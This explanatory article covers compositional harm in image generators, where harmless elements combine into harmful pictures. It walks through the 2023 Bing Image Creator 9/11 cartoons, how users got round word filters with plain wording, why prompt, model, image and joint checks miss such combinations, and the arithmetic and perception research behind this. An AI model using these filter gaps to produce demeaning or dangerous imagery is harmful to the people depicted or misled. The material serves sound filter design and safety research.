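# Harmful images and video made from individually harmless elements

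## How image requests are checked, and how harmless parts make a harmful picture

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. The companies that run these models forbid some kinds of output, such as graphic violence and hateful imagery, and enforce their rules with automatic checks on the prompt and the finished picture. These checks handle compositional harm badly. In compositional harm, the picture as a whole demeans, threatens or endangers someone, although every element in it is acceptable alone. An element can be an object, a person, a phrase, an input image or a video scene, as long as a reviewer could check it on its own. A syringe is ordinary medical equipment and white powder may well be flour, but a picture of the two side by side suggests drug use. Similarly, a child and a wine bottle are each harmless alone, but a picture of them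 together can suggest underage drinking.

### The Bing pictures of October 2023

Microsoft launched its free Bing Image Creator in March 2023 and moved it to DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's newest text-to-image model, at the end of September. Within days, users had made pictures of cartoon characters flying aircraft towards two towers. 404 Media's *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, which broke the story, described a heavily filtered product that refused to draw real people and barred a long list of themes, including violence, terrorism and hate speech. Kotaku's *Microsoft Bing AI Generates Images Of Kirby Doing 9/11* (2023) reported that the banned terms included "9/11", "Twin Towers" and "terrorism". The requests that worked used none of these terms and asked in everyday words for a character, a cockpit and a pair of tall buildings.

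Kotaku also noted that, strictly speaking, the pictures had nothing to do with the attacks of 2001. They showed a cartoon figure in a plane and some generic skyscrapers, and people who knew about the attacks made the connection themselves.

Microsoft told the investigative group Bellingcat that some people were using the tool in ways it had not intended, and that it was adding guardrails. TechYes (2023) carried a report that the company seemed to have blocked the names of the towers, but that users could still get pictures of them by changing the wording slightly. Kotaku listed "Twin Towers" as already banned, so the accounts disagree on timing. Blocking more words was a poor remedy for requests that had never needed them. TweakTown's *Microsoft kills Bing Chat AI image generator after Mickey Mouse 9/11 picture* described the stricter filtering as an over-correction, and a separate report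 from 404 Media found that the tool refused "Julius Caesar" but drew Caligula, Nero and Commodus.

In a similar case two years later, Ricker (2025), in The Verge's *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, got Google's Gemini app to draw Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers without any resistance. This is a looser example of compositional harm because at least one of the requests named the towers, and a word list like those used in 2023 would have blocked it. Ricker also noted that Bing's users, by contrast, had needed to think about their phrasing.

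### One request, four checks

An image model usually runs inside a larger service. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes four places where that service can stop a harmful picture. (The paper's test set is called TwoHamsters because hamsters live peacefully alone but fight to the death when housed together.) Suppose a user asks for a syringe beside a small heap of white powder on a kitchen table.

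A prompt filter checks the text of the request before the service generates anything. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) concluded from experiments that Bing's filter seemed to be a word list, since it refused prompts containing words such as "Hitler" and "torture". The syringe request contains no forbidden words, so a word list would not catch it. More recent prompt filters are trained classifiers or language models that process the entire sentence, and these could in principle flag the pairing. But no prompt filter can examine the picture, which does not exist yet, and the model will fill in whatever the request leaves open. In The Verge's tests, Gemini added period clothing, cars of the right era and even the dates of the events to pictures whose prompts had mentioned neither 9/11 nor the Kennedy assassination.

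The next check is the model itself, which developers can train to refuse some requests or to render them in a harmless way. The model has the full request and decides how the objects are arranged, so it seems well placed to prevent the harm. But Zhang and colleagues argue that developers also train models to follow instructions faithfully, and that this aim often overrides the safety training. If a user asks for two ordinary objects on a table, following the instructions means drawing them.

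The finished picture then goes to an image filter, which receives only the picture. Bing had such a filter in 2023, and users who got past the word list could still receive a notice of "unsafe image content" after generation had started. These filters mostly look for nudity, gore and hate symbols, and the kitchen table picture has none. The harmful relation is visible in the picture, but the designers didn't train the filter to flag it. The only information the filter lacks is the request, which is sometimes needed to tell whether a picture is harmful. For example, a picture of a child holding a dark bottle may come from a prompt about grape juice or one about wine.

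A joint evaluator checks the request and the output together, so it can resolve cases like the bottle. Some services also run a joint check earlier, on the material the user supplies; OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a combined analysis of input images and prompts among its safeguards. A joint evaluator may still lack knowledge of the world. Zhang and colleagues point out that the judgement takes social and cultural reasoning well beyond naming the objects. For example, the same syringe and powder would be on the table if a nurse were dissolving a powdered medicine.

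All four checks end when the service delivers the picture. Where somebody posts it, and under what caption, is beyond their reach.

Each filter in this chain can block a request on its own. *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, describes the basic pipeline as a rule that the user receives a picture only if the prompt checker approves the request and the image checker approves the result. Under that rule, an extra filter can only block more pictures, whether harmful or harmless. How much it reduces harm depends on whether it catches what the earlier filters miss. If every filter judges elements one at a time, adding more of them helps very little.

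Zhang and colleagues hold that each layer of checks has its own gap that lets compositional harm through. This is convincing for word lists and nudity detectors, but too strong for prompt filters in general, because one trained prompt classifier flagged most of the harmful pairs in their own tests.

### Measuring a filter

A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Judging a filter requires both numbers. For example, a filter that flags 80 of 100 harmful pictures and 45 of 900 harmless ones has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

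When harmful pictures are rare, as they are in everyday use, most of the pictures this filter flags are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 pictures were harmful, it would still catch 80 of them, but it would also flag 4,995 harmless pictures, about 62 for each harmful one it caught. The number of mistakes grows with the number of images. Users of OpenAI's tools create 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If nearly all of those are harmless, a false-positive rate of just 1% would mean close to 40 million mistaken blocks every week. Researchers call this over-blocking, and the refusal of Julius Caesar is a small example of it.

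A prompt filter can catch most harmful prompts if it also flags many harmless ones, as measurements published by Jin and colleagues in 2025 show. They ran filters on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 harmful ones, 2,000 of which came from a collection written to evade filters. A word list caught 15.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, caught 90.8% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 54.8% of the harmless ones. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions reduced the false positives to 28.7% and lowered the share of harmful prompts it caught by about four points. A good part of the error therefore came from where the model set the threshold for calling a prompt harmful, which instructions could change.

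Better figures come from a working service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the prompt layer caught 77% of rule-breaking test pictures, the image layer 87%, and the two together 96%, so each layer caught some pictures the other missed. The figures cover all sorts of violations, however, and don't separate out pictures made entirely from harmless elements.

### Measuring a generator

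The usual measure for a generator, or for a whole service, is the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests that end in an output judged harmful. The word "attack" comes from security research and implies nothing about the user's skill or intent. The rate depends on how outputs are judged, and judgments of the same pictures can differ. The OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023), an entry in its database of AI incidents, includes machine-written notes that class five of seven press articles about the same Bing pictures as reports of harm done and the other two as reports of harm that might follow.

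In tests of compositional harm, a model can produce a harmless picture because its training steered it away from the harm, or because it is bad at drawing and left something out. Zhang and colleagues therefore use several measures. The realisation rate is the share of test prompts for which all the requested concepts appear in the picture. The defence rate is the share of prompts that do not produce the harmful combination, for whatever reason. The conditional defence rate is the defence rate among only those pictures in which all the concepts appear.

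A hypothetical test shows why the distinction matters. An older and a newer model receive the same 100 prompts, each combining a child with a wine bottle in a harmful way.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures showing both child and bottle (realisation rate) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Harmful pictures (attack success rate) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 81 of 100 (81%) |
| Defence rate | 46 of 100 (46%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |
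| Harmless pictures among those showing both (conditional defence rate) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

When the child and the bottle both appear in the picture, each model avoids the harmful scene one time in ten. The newer model's overall defence rate is much lower largely because 40 of the older model's 46 "defences" are pictures with something missing. The danger to the public did increase, so the overall rate is still useful. It also counts outright refusals, which produce no picture and so don't affect the conditional rate, measured only on pictures that contain both elements.

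In 2023, Bellingcat reporters gave four image generators a prompt that described a militant scene without naming any organisation. Bing's tool, which used DALL-E 3, produced an image recognisable as Islamic State propaganda. The other three got the scene wrong, for example by leaving out a kneeling figure or putting the wrong thing on the flag. One prompt proves little by itself, but a reader who saw only the harmless results could easily have mistaken these errors for better safeguards.

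### Three other failures that look similar

Explicit prohibited content is the easiest to distinguish from compositional harm. A picture with a Nazi flag in it may break a service's rules whatever else it shows, and a detector can catch it by recognising the flag alone. Removing elements one at a time is a workable test. The content is explicit if a single element is enough to break the rules, and the harm is compositional if, as with a picture of a syringe and powder, removing either element makes the picture harmless.

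A compositional request uses words in their ordinary sense, such as "syringe" for a syringe, so a filter has no hidden meaning to decode. This differs from a request that disguises a forbidden term with a misspelling or code word. The filter fails to match the disguised term, but could refuse the request if it decoded the term correctly.

Some altered pictures exploit a weakness in the detector itself. Someone changes the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern that makes the software misclassify the image. Undoing the change makes the detector work again. By contrast, a filter that passes the kitchen table picture may have identified both objects correctly.

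For this reason, Zhang and colleagues exclude obfuscated words and adversarial noise from their tests and admit only ordinary requests made in a single round. The border with disguised words is still blurry, and the Bing case is a borderline example. Jin and colleagues define a jailbreak as the conversion of a prohibited prompt into one that gets past the checks. Many of Bing's users presumably started from a prohibited idea and looked for permitted words, which fits this definition. Yet the words they found were plain descriptions that someone who had never heard of the ban could have typed. Whether the case counts as evasion depends on how the user arrived at the words, but the filter receives only the request. The compositional description is more useful to a filter's designer, because better spelling correction would not have helped.

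### The forms it takes

The simplest case is a set of objects combined in one picture, such as the syringe and the powder or the cartoon pilot and the towers. The harmful meaning comes entirely from which objects appear together and how they are arranged.

In other cases, a harmless picture is combined with harmless text. A photograph of a bleach bottle and the phrase "a glass every morning" are each harmless, but if a generator prints the phrase on the photograph, the resulting image encourages people to drink bleach. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a different threat from the one they study, partly because it depends on how well a model can draw legible text.

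Harm can also build up over several inputs or steps. A user may upload two innocent photographs and ask the service to merge them, or start from one innocent picture and ask for an addition. In The Verge's tests, Gemini drew the supposed second gunman of the Kennedy assassination holding a camera, then replaced the camera with a rifle after one short instruction. In video, harm can also come from the order of scenes. A system that checks each upload or instruction separately may never check the finished combination.

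## Why approving every part does not approve the whole

Better detectors for syringes, powders, children and bottles would not solve the problem, because a check that approves elements one at a time would miss these pictures even if it judged every element correctly. This follows from the formal definition of compositional harm, and some short arithmetic shows how much slightly more sophisticated rules can catch.

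### The definition

Zhang and colleagues call the elements "concepts" and define compositional harm like this:

$$(\forall v_i \in V,\; F(v_i) = 1) \;\wedge\; F(G(V)) = 0$$

$V$ is the set of requested concepts, $v_1$ to $v_n$, such as a syringe and white powder. $G$ is the generation system, and $G(V)$ is the picture it makes from all the concepts together. $F$ is a safety test that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\wedge$ means "and". In words, every concept passes the test by itself, but the generated picture fails it.

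The definition applies $F$ to the finished picture, and $G$ determines the arrangement of the objects. The same request for a syringe and powder can therefore meet the definition on one attempt and not on the next, if the second picture happens to include a nurse.

Zhang and colleagues count an output as harmful only if it is unsafe and shows every requested concept. An output can meet both conditions without the combination having caused the harm, as would a picture of a syringe, some powder and an unrelated bloody wound. According to the paper, the automatic evaluator also assesses whether the combination caused the harm, but it gives separate results only for the two concepts and for overall safety.

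The definition also covers larger sets. One of the paper's examples is a bent spoon, a lit candle and a tourniquet, which together suggest someone preparing drugs. However, the formula tests only each concept alone and the whole picture, so a child, a wine bottle and a chair also qualify as a harmful triple, even though the chair adds nothing to the harm. To isolate harm that needs all three, the definition would also have to require every pair to be harmless.

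### Blocking a picture if any element fails

The simplest rule blocks a picture if any of its elements fails $F$. In compositional harm, every element passes, so the rule approves the picture. An operator could make the rule block the syringe and powder by declaring syringes unsafe, but the rule would then also block vaccination posters and first-aid diagrams.

### Adding up risk scores

A less crude rule gives each element a risk score and blocks the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. This works for one harmful pair. Suppose the syringe and the powder score 3 each and the threshold is 5. Either one alone passes, but together they score 6, so the rule blocks the picture.

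It breaks down when there are two harmful pairs that become harmless if they swap members. The syringe with white powder and the child with the wine bottle are two such pairs: a syringe with a child is a vaccination, and white powder with a wine bottle is an ordinary kitchen. Write $s$, $p$, $c$ and $b$ for the scores of the syringe, powder, child and bottle, and $T$ for the threshold. A correct rule needs all of the following:

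$$s + p > T \qquad c + b > T$$
$$s + c \le T \qquad p + b \le T$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives $s + p + c + b > 2T$. Adding the two in the bottom line gives $s + p + c + b \le 2T$. They can't both be true, so no set of scores works. Negative scores don't help, and neither does learning the scores from more data. Many classifiers turn the total into a probability, but that only expresses the same threshold as a probability.

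There are other examples. The 51 harmful pairs in the TwoHamsters test set include a mask with a bank and a cigarette with a campus, but a mask on a campus or a cigarette outside a bank is unremarkable.

Hessel and Lee (2020) showed in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* that an additive score can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules that take two yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The exceptions are "exclusive or" (yes if exactly one input is yes) and its opposite (yes if the inputs match). Crossing pairs follow the opposite rule. For example, if one input is whether the picture has a syringe (yes) or a bottle (no), and the other is whether it has powder (yes) or a child (no), the picture is harmful when the two inputs match.

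With more inputs, additive scores do much worse. Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random rules with three inputs from a text and three from an image, and no additive score fitted any of them perfectly. But random rules are a poor guide to real harms, many of which may be simple cases where two particular things must both be present.

### Scoring pairs

Scoring pairs removes the contradiction, because a table can mark "syringe with powder" as harmful and "syringe with child" as harmless without either entry constraining the other. But someone has to fill in the table, and a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts gives 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. A reviewer who judged one combination every second without stopping would need 19 months for the pairs and more than 5,000 years for the triples. TwoHamsters contains 51 pairs, about one in a million of the pairs possible with that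 vocabulary.

Nearly all of those pairs are harmless, so in practice nobody needs to review them all. Zhang and colleagues had a language model propose suspicious pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts then picked the usable ones. This method finds associations that people have already made, but a new meme or news event can make a harmless pair harmful, and the table will be out of date until someone notices.

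A pair table also blocks too much. The TwoHamsters list includes a car with a wine bottle, presumably because the pair suggests drunk driving, but a table that blocks this pair would also block a picture of someone loading shopping that includes wine into the boot.

A trained detector can do better than a table because it can apply what it learned from one pair to another. Zhang and colleagues trained two image filters on half of their pairs and tested them on the other half. The filters caught 68% and 70% of the harmful pictures, up from 21% and 25% before training. When the test pairs had also appeared in training, they caught 91% and 85%.

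### How much each part reveals on its own

Information theory can measure how much of the harm is visible in the parts. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses "synergy" to mean information about a label that appears only when both parts are available.

In a simple example, one fair coin toss decides whether a picture contains a syringe and another decides whether it contains white powder. Under the "and" rule, the picture is harmful only if both appear, which happens a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about whether the picture is harmful is $-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34$, or about 0.81 bits.

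Suppose a filter can detect only the syringe. If there is no syringe, the picture is certainly harmless. If there is one, the odds of harm are even and a full bit of uncertainty remains. On average half a bit remains, so the syringe alone supplies about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits. The powder alone supplies the same amount.

Under "exclusive or", neither part alone gives any information about the label. Whatever the first coin toss shows, the label still has even odds, but the two tosses together determine it. Crossing pairs behave the same way if all four pictures are equally common. In that case, detecting a syringe does not help a filter predict whether the picture is harmful.

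The total information that two parts give about a label consists of what they share, what is unique to each, and synergy. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) equates the information from one part alone with the shared information plus that part's unique information, and defines synergy as what remains of the total after subtracting the shared and unique information. These identities don't determine how much is shared, so Liang and colleagues keep each part's own relation to the label fixed, vary how often the parts occur together, and look for the arrangement in which the two together reveal the least about the label.

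In that arrangement for "and", the syringe and the powder always appear together or not at all, and half of the cases where both appear are harmful. The powder then adds no information beyond the syringe's, so the total is 0.31 bits. The real total is half a bit higher, and that difference is the synergy.

| | "And" | "Exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the label | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
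| Information from one part alone | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Shared information | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Synergy | 0.50 bits | 1 bit |
| Can an additive score solve it? | Yes | No |

Synergy doesn't by itself mean that adding up scores will fail. The "and" case has half a bit of synergy, and an additive score still classifies every picture correctly.

Liang and colleagues also estimated synergy in real datasets. It made up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0 and 83% in CLEVR, two collections of questions about pictures, but was close to zero in a set of hospital records. Across ten designs, models captured an average of 0.21 bits of synergy, compared with 0.41 bits of shared information. The exact amounts are unreliable, because the two estimation methods gave only 0.14 and 0.15 bits on artificial data with a true synergy of about 0.56 bits.

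Newer models are much better at combining images and text. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied the same method to 26 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. On two of four multiple-choice benchmarks, models with more synergy were clearly more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. On the other two, where knowledge from text mattered more, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43. None of the four benchmarks tests safety.

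### Testing whether a model uses the combination

A model can perform well on images with text without ever combining information from the two. Hessel and Lee's test, EMAP, runs the model on every text paired with every image, including mismatched pairs. It then averages the model's scores for each text across all images, and for each image across all texts. For each pair, adding the text's average to the image's average and subtracting the overall average gives the closest approximation of the model that treats text and image separately. If this approximation is as accurate as the model, combining text and image did not improve the model's accuracy.

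In the crossing pairs, a perfect model gives 1 to the two harmful pictures and 0 to the two harmless ones. Every average is 0.5, so the imitation gives all four pictures 0.5, and its scores don't separate the harmful pictures from the harmless ones. Under "and", the model's scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The imitation's scores are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the harmful picture from the other three.

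On VQA 2.0, which was balanced so that the image matters, replacing a model with its additive imitation cut accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, the replacement lowered performance by essentially nothing. In one of these, judging the sentiment of tweets, the best model scored 80.9%, its additive imitation 80.7%, and a simple additive model 76.1%. The best model's ability to combine text and image therefore explains little of its lead over the simple model.

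Those models are from 2020, but safety benchmarks still have a similar problem. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026, a different group from the TwoHamsters team) audited five public benchmarks and found that the label could be predicted from the image alone in all of them. In one, each of the 578 images kept the same label whatever the user asked. The group then paired harmless and harmful requests with identical photographs, so the image no longer helped predict the label, but the wording of the request did. A simple classifier given a blank grey canvas instead of the photograph ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 96% of the time.

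To rule out both shortcuts, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built 600 groups of four. Each group crosses a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act, and only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe. An example is asking how to serve food that the photograph shows to be spoiled. A rule that uses only the image or only the request can put the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. (*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) builds similar sets of four, and hateful meme datasets use a related device, the benign confounder, which is a copy of a hateful meme with the image or text swapped to make it harmless.)

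A linear classifier reading the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, put the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups. This does not prove that the model understood the image and the request jointly, because the classifier still reached 93.0% when the researchers had the model process them separately and joined the results. With a smaller model, SmolVLM2, the figures were 93.0% for joint processing and 85.9% for separate processing.

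A linear classifier on joined results is an additive score. By the arithmetic above, it can succeed on these groups because they follow the "and" pattern. The experiment does not show how well the same models would handle crossing pairs, where an additive score over the elements must fail.

### The test that the definition takes for granted

The definition's weak point is $F$, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an ideal test that agrees with platform policies and human judgement. No such test exists, and people disagree about many combinations. For example, the TwoHamsters list includes a child in an arcade as a picture of underage gambling, but many parents would think it showed a birthday party.

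The proof about additive scores also depends on $F$. Someone who found any picture of a child with a syringe disturbing would no longer require the vaccination picture to pass, and a suitable set of scores would then exist. The any-element rule fails whatever $F$ is, but the number of pictures it misses depends on whose $F$ is used to count them.

A detector that examines everything together still needs a way to determine what the combination means. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) reports two opposite kinds of error in MiShield-8B, its own detector for sets of images. MiShield-8B sometimes linked harmless but suspicious-looking objects into a story about illicit trade, and sometimes explained away real warning signs, for example by treating pills and a digital scale as the packaging of sweets. Both count as errors only because the people who labelled the images had already decided what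 each set meant.

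## How people read meaning from a whole scene

Psychologists have found that people looking at a picture register many relations between its objects within a fraction of a second, often while concentrating on something else, and that an object's surroundings affect what people take it to be. This helps explain why people notice combinations that a filter built around single elements lets through. However, in the experiments below, psychologists measured how well people recognised objects and actions, or what emotion they saw in a face, and did not ask anyone whether a picture was hateful or dangerous.

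### Spotting what is out of place

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed in *Scene Perception* that five kinds of relation distinguish a real scene from a jumble of objects. They illustrated each relation with a fire hydrant that violated it.

| Relation | In a normal scene | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Objects rest on a surface | A hydrant floats in the air |
| Interposition | Objects hide what is behind them | A building shows through the hydrant |
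| Probability | Objects belong in the setting | A hydrant stands in a kitchen |
| Position | Objects occupy their usual place in the setting | A hydrant stands on top of a mailbox |
| Size | Objects have a plausible size next to others | A hydrant is larger than a building |

The difference between probability and position matters for image filters because a list of objects can show that a hydrant doesn't belong in a kitchen, but not that a hydrant is on top of a mailbox, since both objects belong on a street. If people identified objects first and worked out their arrangement afterwards, they should notice the hydrant in the kitchen more easily than the one on the mailbox.

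Biederman and colleagues showed 48 people drawings for 150 milliseconds each, too short for the eyes to move to a second point. Before each drawing, participants read the name of an object and saw a mark where it would appear. They then pressed one key if the object looked normal and another if something was wrong with its relation to the scene. They caught 88% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the normal objects. They detected misplaced objects about as well as improbable ones, and had serious trouble only with interposition, where the background shows through the object.

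A separate experiment tested whether these relations affect how well people recognize the object itself. Ninety-six students read a name such as "fire hydrant", saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a dot marking one spot. They said whether the named object had been at that spot. They missed it 24.9% of the time when it fitted the scene and 45.0% of the time when it broke one or more of the relations.

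Participants might simply have said "no" whenever something looked odd. To check, Biederman and colleagues calculated $d'$, a measure of sensitivity that takes false alarms into account:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and someone who only guesses has a sensitivity of 0. Sensitivity fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects with one, two and three violations, so people did become worse at seeing the object.

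Other objects in the same drawing were as easy to see as before. A sofa floating over a street, for example, did not make it harder to see a hydrant standing normally on the pavement. Biederman and colleagues concluded that viewers had understood the scene correctly, and that this understanding either hindered or failed to help them in recognising the object that didn't fit. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects stood in proper spatial relations to each other.

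People may take in some information about a whole scene before they recognise its category. In *The Briefest of Glances*, observers needed 19 to 67 milliseconds to reach 75% accuracy on a range of scene judgements, and they needed less time to classify a scene by its overall properties than by its basic category.

These five relations would be a poor basis for a safety filter, though. A syringe beside white powder on a kitchen table rests on a surface, has the right size, hides what is behind it, and is at most a little improbable. A filter that looked for odd arrangements would allow that image but block the hydrant on the mailbox. Biederman and colleagues pointed out that the five relations only establish that a scene is well formed, and that two well-formed scenes can have completely different meanings. They compared this to grammar, since knowing that a sentence is grammatical doesn't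 tell anyone what it means.

### Who does what to whom

Many pictures are harmful because of the roles people play in them. A picture of an adult handing a wine bottle to a child has the same elements and action as one of a child handing the bottle to an adult. The first suggests that the adult is giving the child alcohol, while the second could show a child helping to clear the table.

Hafri and Firestone (2021), in *The Perception of Relations*, describe relations between objects as structured. In their example, a cat on a mat, ON(cat, mat), and a mat on a cat, ON(mat, cat), have the same objects and the same relation and differ only in order. Their review gathers evidence that people see this structure directly, much as they see colour or shape.

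In 2013, Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed English-speaking adults pictures of events, such as a girl pushing a boy, for 37 or 73 milliseconds, then asked questions such as whether the boy was performing the action. *Thematic roles*, which discusses the experiment, reports that the answers were better than chance even at 37 milliseconds. It adds that participants could in principle have succeeded by recognising "someone who pushes" and "someone being pushed", without any general idea of an actor and a recipient, but that the speed of their answers makes a general idea more likely. Body posture was an important cue.

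People can do better than chance while still making many errors, and they need longer to answer more detailed questions. In *Actions at a glance* (2025), 30 people viewed 70 photographs and described what they had seen. They picked up some information about the action after 60 milliseconds, but needed about 100 to recognise a specific one such as making pottery. People did much worse with line drawings of complex scenes in a 2007 experiment by Dobel and colleagues, correctly identifying the action in only 19% of trials after 100 milliseconds and 46% after 300. Even a person may therefore need more than a glance to understand a crowded generated picture.

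Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland (2016), in *Extraction of Event Roles From Visual Scenes is Rapid, Automatic*, tested whether people notice roles (who is acting on whom) without trying to. They showed 24 participants a long series of photographs in which a man did something to a woman, or a woman to a man, such as kicking, feeding or filming. Participants only had to press a button to show which side of the screen the man was on, or the woman for some participants. They took 386 milliseconds on average if that person's role had changed since the previous photograph, and 380 if it had stayed the same. The task did not depend on roles, so the delay suggests that participants noticed them anyway.

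Occasional questions about the action might have drawn attention to the roles, so Hafri and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 new participants, without those questions or any mention of actions in the instructions. The delay shrank to 3 milliseconds but did not disappear. Both delays are tiny, and the group could detect them only because each participant responded to more than a thousand photographs. The delays are good evidence that people process roles automatically, but they don't measure how often people get the roles right.

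People also recognise the same relation across quite different objects, which a table of forbidden pairs can't do. In one experiment that Hafri and Firestone describe, participants watched a stream of pictures for a target, such as a phone in a basket. A picture of a knife in a cup led to more false alarms than one of a marker lying on a rubbish bin. The knife and cup look nothing like the phone and basket, but in both pictures one object is inside the other.

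Hafri and Firestone caution that few of the relations in their review had passed every test for direct perception, and that some of the socially important ones, including helping and hindering, had undergone none of those tests.

### When the surroundings change the part

The surroundings in a scene can change what a viewer takes one of its parts to be. The same patch of white powder looks like flour beside a mixing bowl and like a drug beside a syringe. The formal definition of compositional harm can obscure this, because it can be read as implying that the concepts stay the same and only their combined meaning changes.

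Most research on how people read a whole scene has used faces. In 1935, Kline and Johannsen showed people photographs of an actress posing 20 facial expressions. Viewers identified the expressions better when the photographs included her shoulders and upper body than when they were cropped to her face. *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization* (Szaszkó and Loebus, 2026) cites more recent work in which nearby objects led viewers to judge a pleasant face as unpleasant, or a change of context led them to see a completely different emotion in the same face.

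In the most famous example, from the 1910s, the Soviet film director Lev Kuleshov reportedly combined one shot of an actor's neutral face with shots of a dead woman, a bowl of soup and a girl playing. Audiences are said to have seen grief, hunger and joy in the same face. The footage is lost, and Barratt, Rédei and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Kuleshov effect really exist?*, attribute the story to "film mythology".

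Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Prince and Hensley (1992) showed 137 students a professionally made version and found no effect, with most reporting no emotion in the face. But the test was weak because each student saw only one sequence and already knew about the effect.

Mobbs, Weiskopf and colleagues (2006), in *The Kuleshov Effect*, did find an effect, though in a small sample of 14 participants. They paired faces with short neutral or emotional films, and the films changed the expression and state of mind that participants attributed to identical faces. Brain scans also showed an interaction in the right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when subtly happy or fearful faces appeared with positive or negative films. An interaction means that the response to two things together differs from the sum of the responses to each, so this is a brain-imaging example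 of a pattern that additive scores cannot fully reproduce.

The Kuleshov effect may not require film. In *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs*, Mullennix, Barber and Cory (2019) showed participants a pleasant or unpleasant photograph followed by a neutral face. More participants called the face happy after a pleasant photograph, and more called it sad or fearful after an unpleasant one, although they had to remember the first photograph for at least ten seconds.

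Szaszkó and Loebus used a similar design with short videos of faces and got a much weaker result. Their 32 participants each completed 486 trials. In each trial, they rated a photograph from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), watched a neutral face, rated the face on the same scale and chose an emotion for it.

| Type of photograph | Average rating of the photograph | Average rating of the face after it |
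|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5.74 | 3.98 |
| Neutral | 4.51 | 3.93 |
| Negative | 2.96 | 3.87 |

Positive and negative photographs differed by 2.78 points, while the faces that followed them differed by 0.11, about 4% as much. The difference between the faces is statistically reliable but far too small to notice in everyday life. The photographs did not detectably affect which emotion participants chose.

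This is a strict test, and Szaszkó and Loebus acknowledge that it removed much of what makes the film version work. The actors looked straight into the camera, so nothing implied they were reacting to the photograph, and participants had to stop and rate the photograph before they saw the face. The faces also weren't perfectly neutral, since participants saw an emotion in 29% of them even after a neutral photograph.

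Researchers also disagree about what happens when the effect occurs. Based on brain recordings, Calbi, Siri and colleagues (2019) suggested in *How context influences the interpretation of facial expressions* that viewers attribute to the face an emotion they expect from the context, without perceiving it there. In *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used authentic film and found different patterns of brain activity when the neutral face appeared in frightening and happy sequences. They described this part of their analysis as exploratory.

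The film experiments are an imperfect guide to single generated pictures, because they show a face and its context at different moments. A picture shows both in the same frame, as in the photographs of 1935. The experiments are more relevant to video. They suggest that the order of scenes influences viewers more when the editing implies that a character is reacting to something, while simply placing one image after another may have very little effect.

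### Seeing a relation and judging it

Hafri and Firestone distinguish what people see from what they work out. Someone looking at a car in a showroom sees its colour, and may work out from its appearance that it is popular. Seeing is fast and automatic, and what people see often stays the same even when they know it is wrong. For example, people watching a mime have the impression of a wall even though they know there isn't one.

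By this standard, viewers infer that a scene is harmful rather than seeing it directly. A viewer may well see directly that a child is drinking from a bottle. But deciding that the bottle holds wine takes knowledge of labels and bottle shapes, and objecting to the scene takes a view about children and alcohol. The visible relation between the child and the bottle would be the same if the bottle held grape juice.

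The 2023 Bing pictures depended even more on knowledge, because viewers had to know about the 2001 attacks to understand the reference. Experiments with fire hydrants and tests of whether people can tell who is pushing whom don't measure this kind of understanding. Viewers from different countries or generations could agree on every object and relation in a picture and still disagree about its meaning.

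Practice might let people perceive relations they would otherwise have to judge. Hafri and Firestone leave open whether people can learn to perceive a new relation automatically, and suggest athletes as a possible case, because certain distances on the field have consequences in their sport. If such learning is possible, an experienced moderator might immediately recognise a familiar hateful combination that a newcomer would need explained. This is still speculation, and practice would not help with combinations that have only just appeared.

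### Comparing models with people

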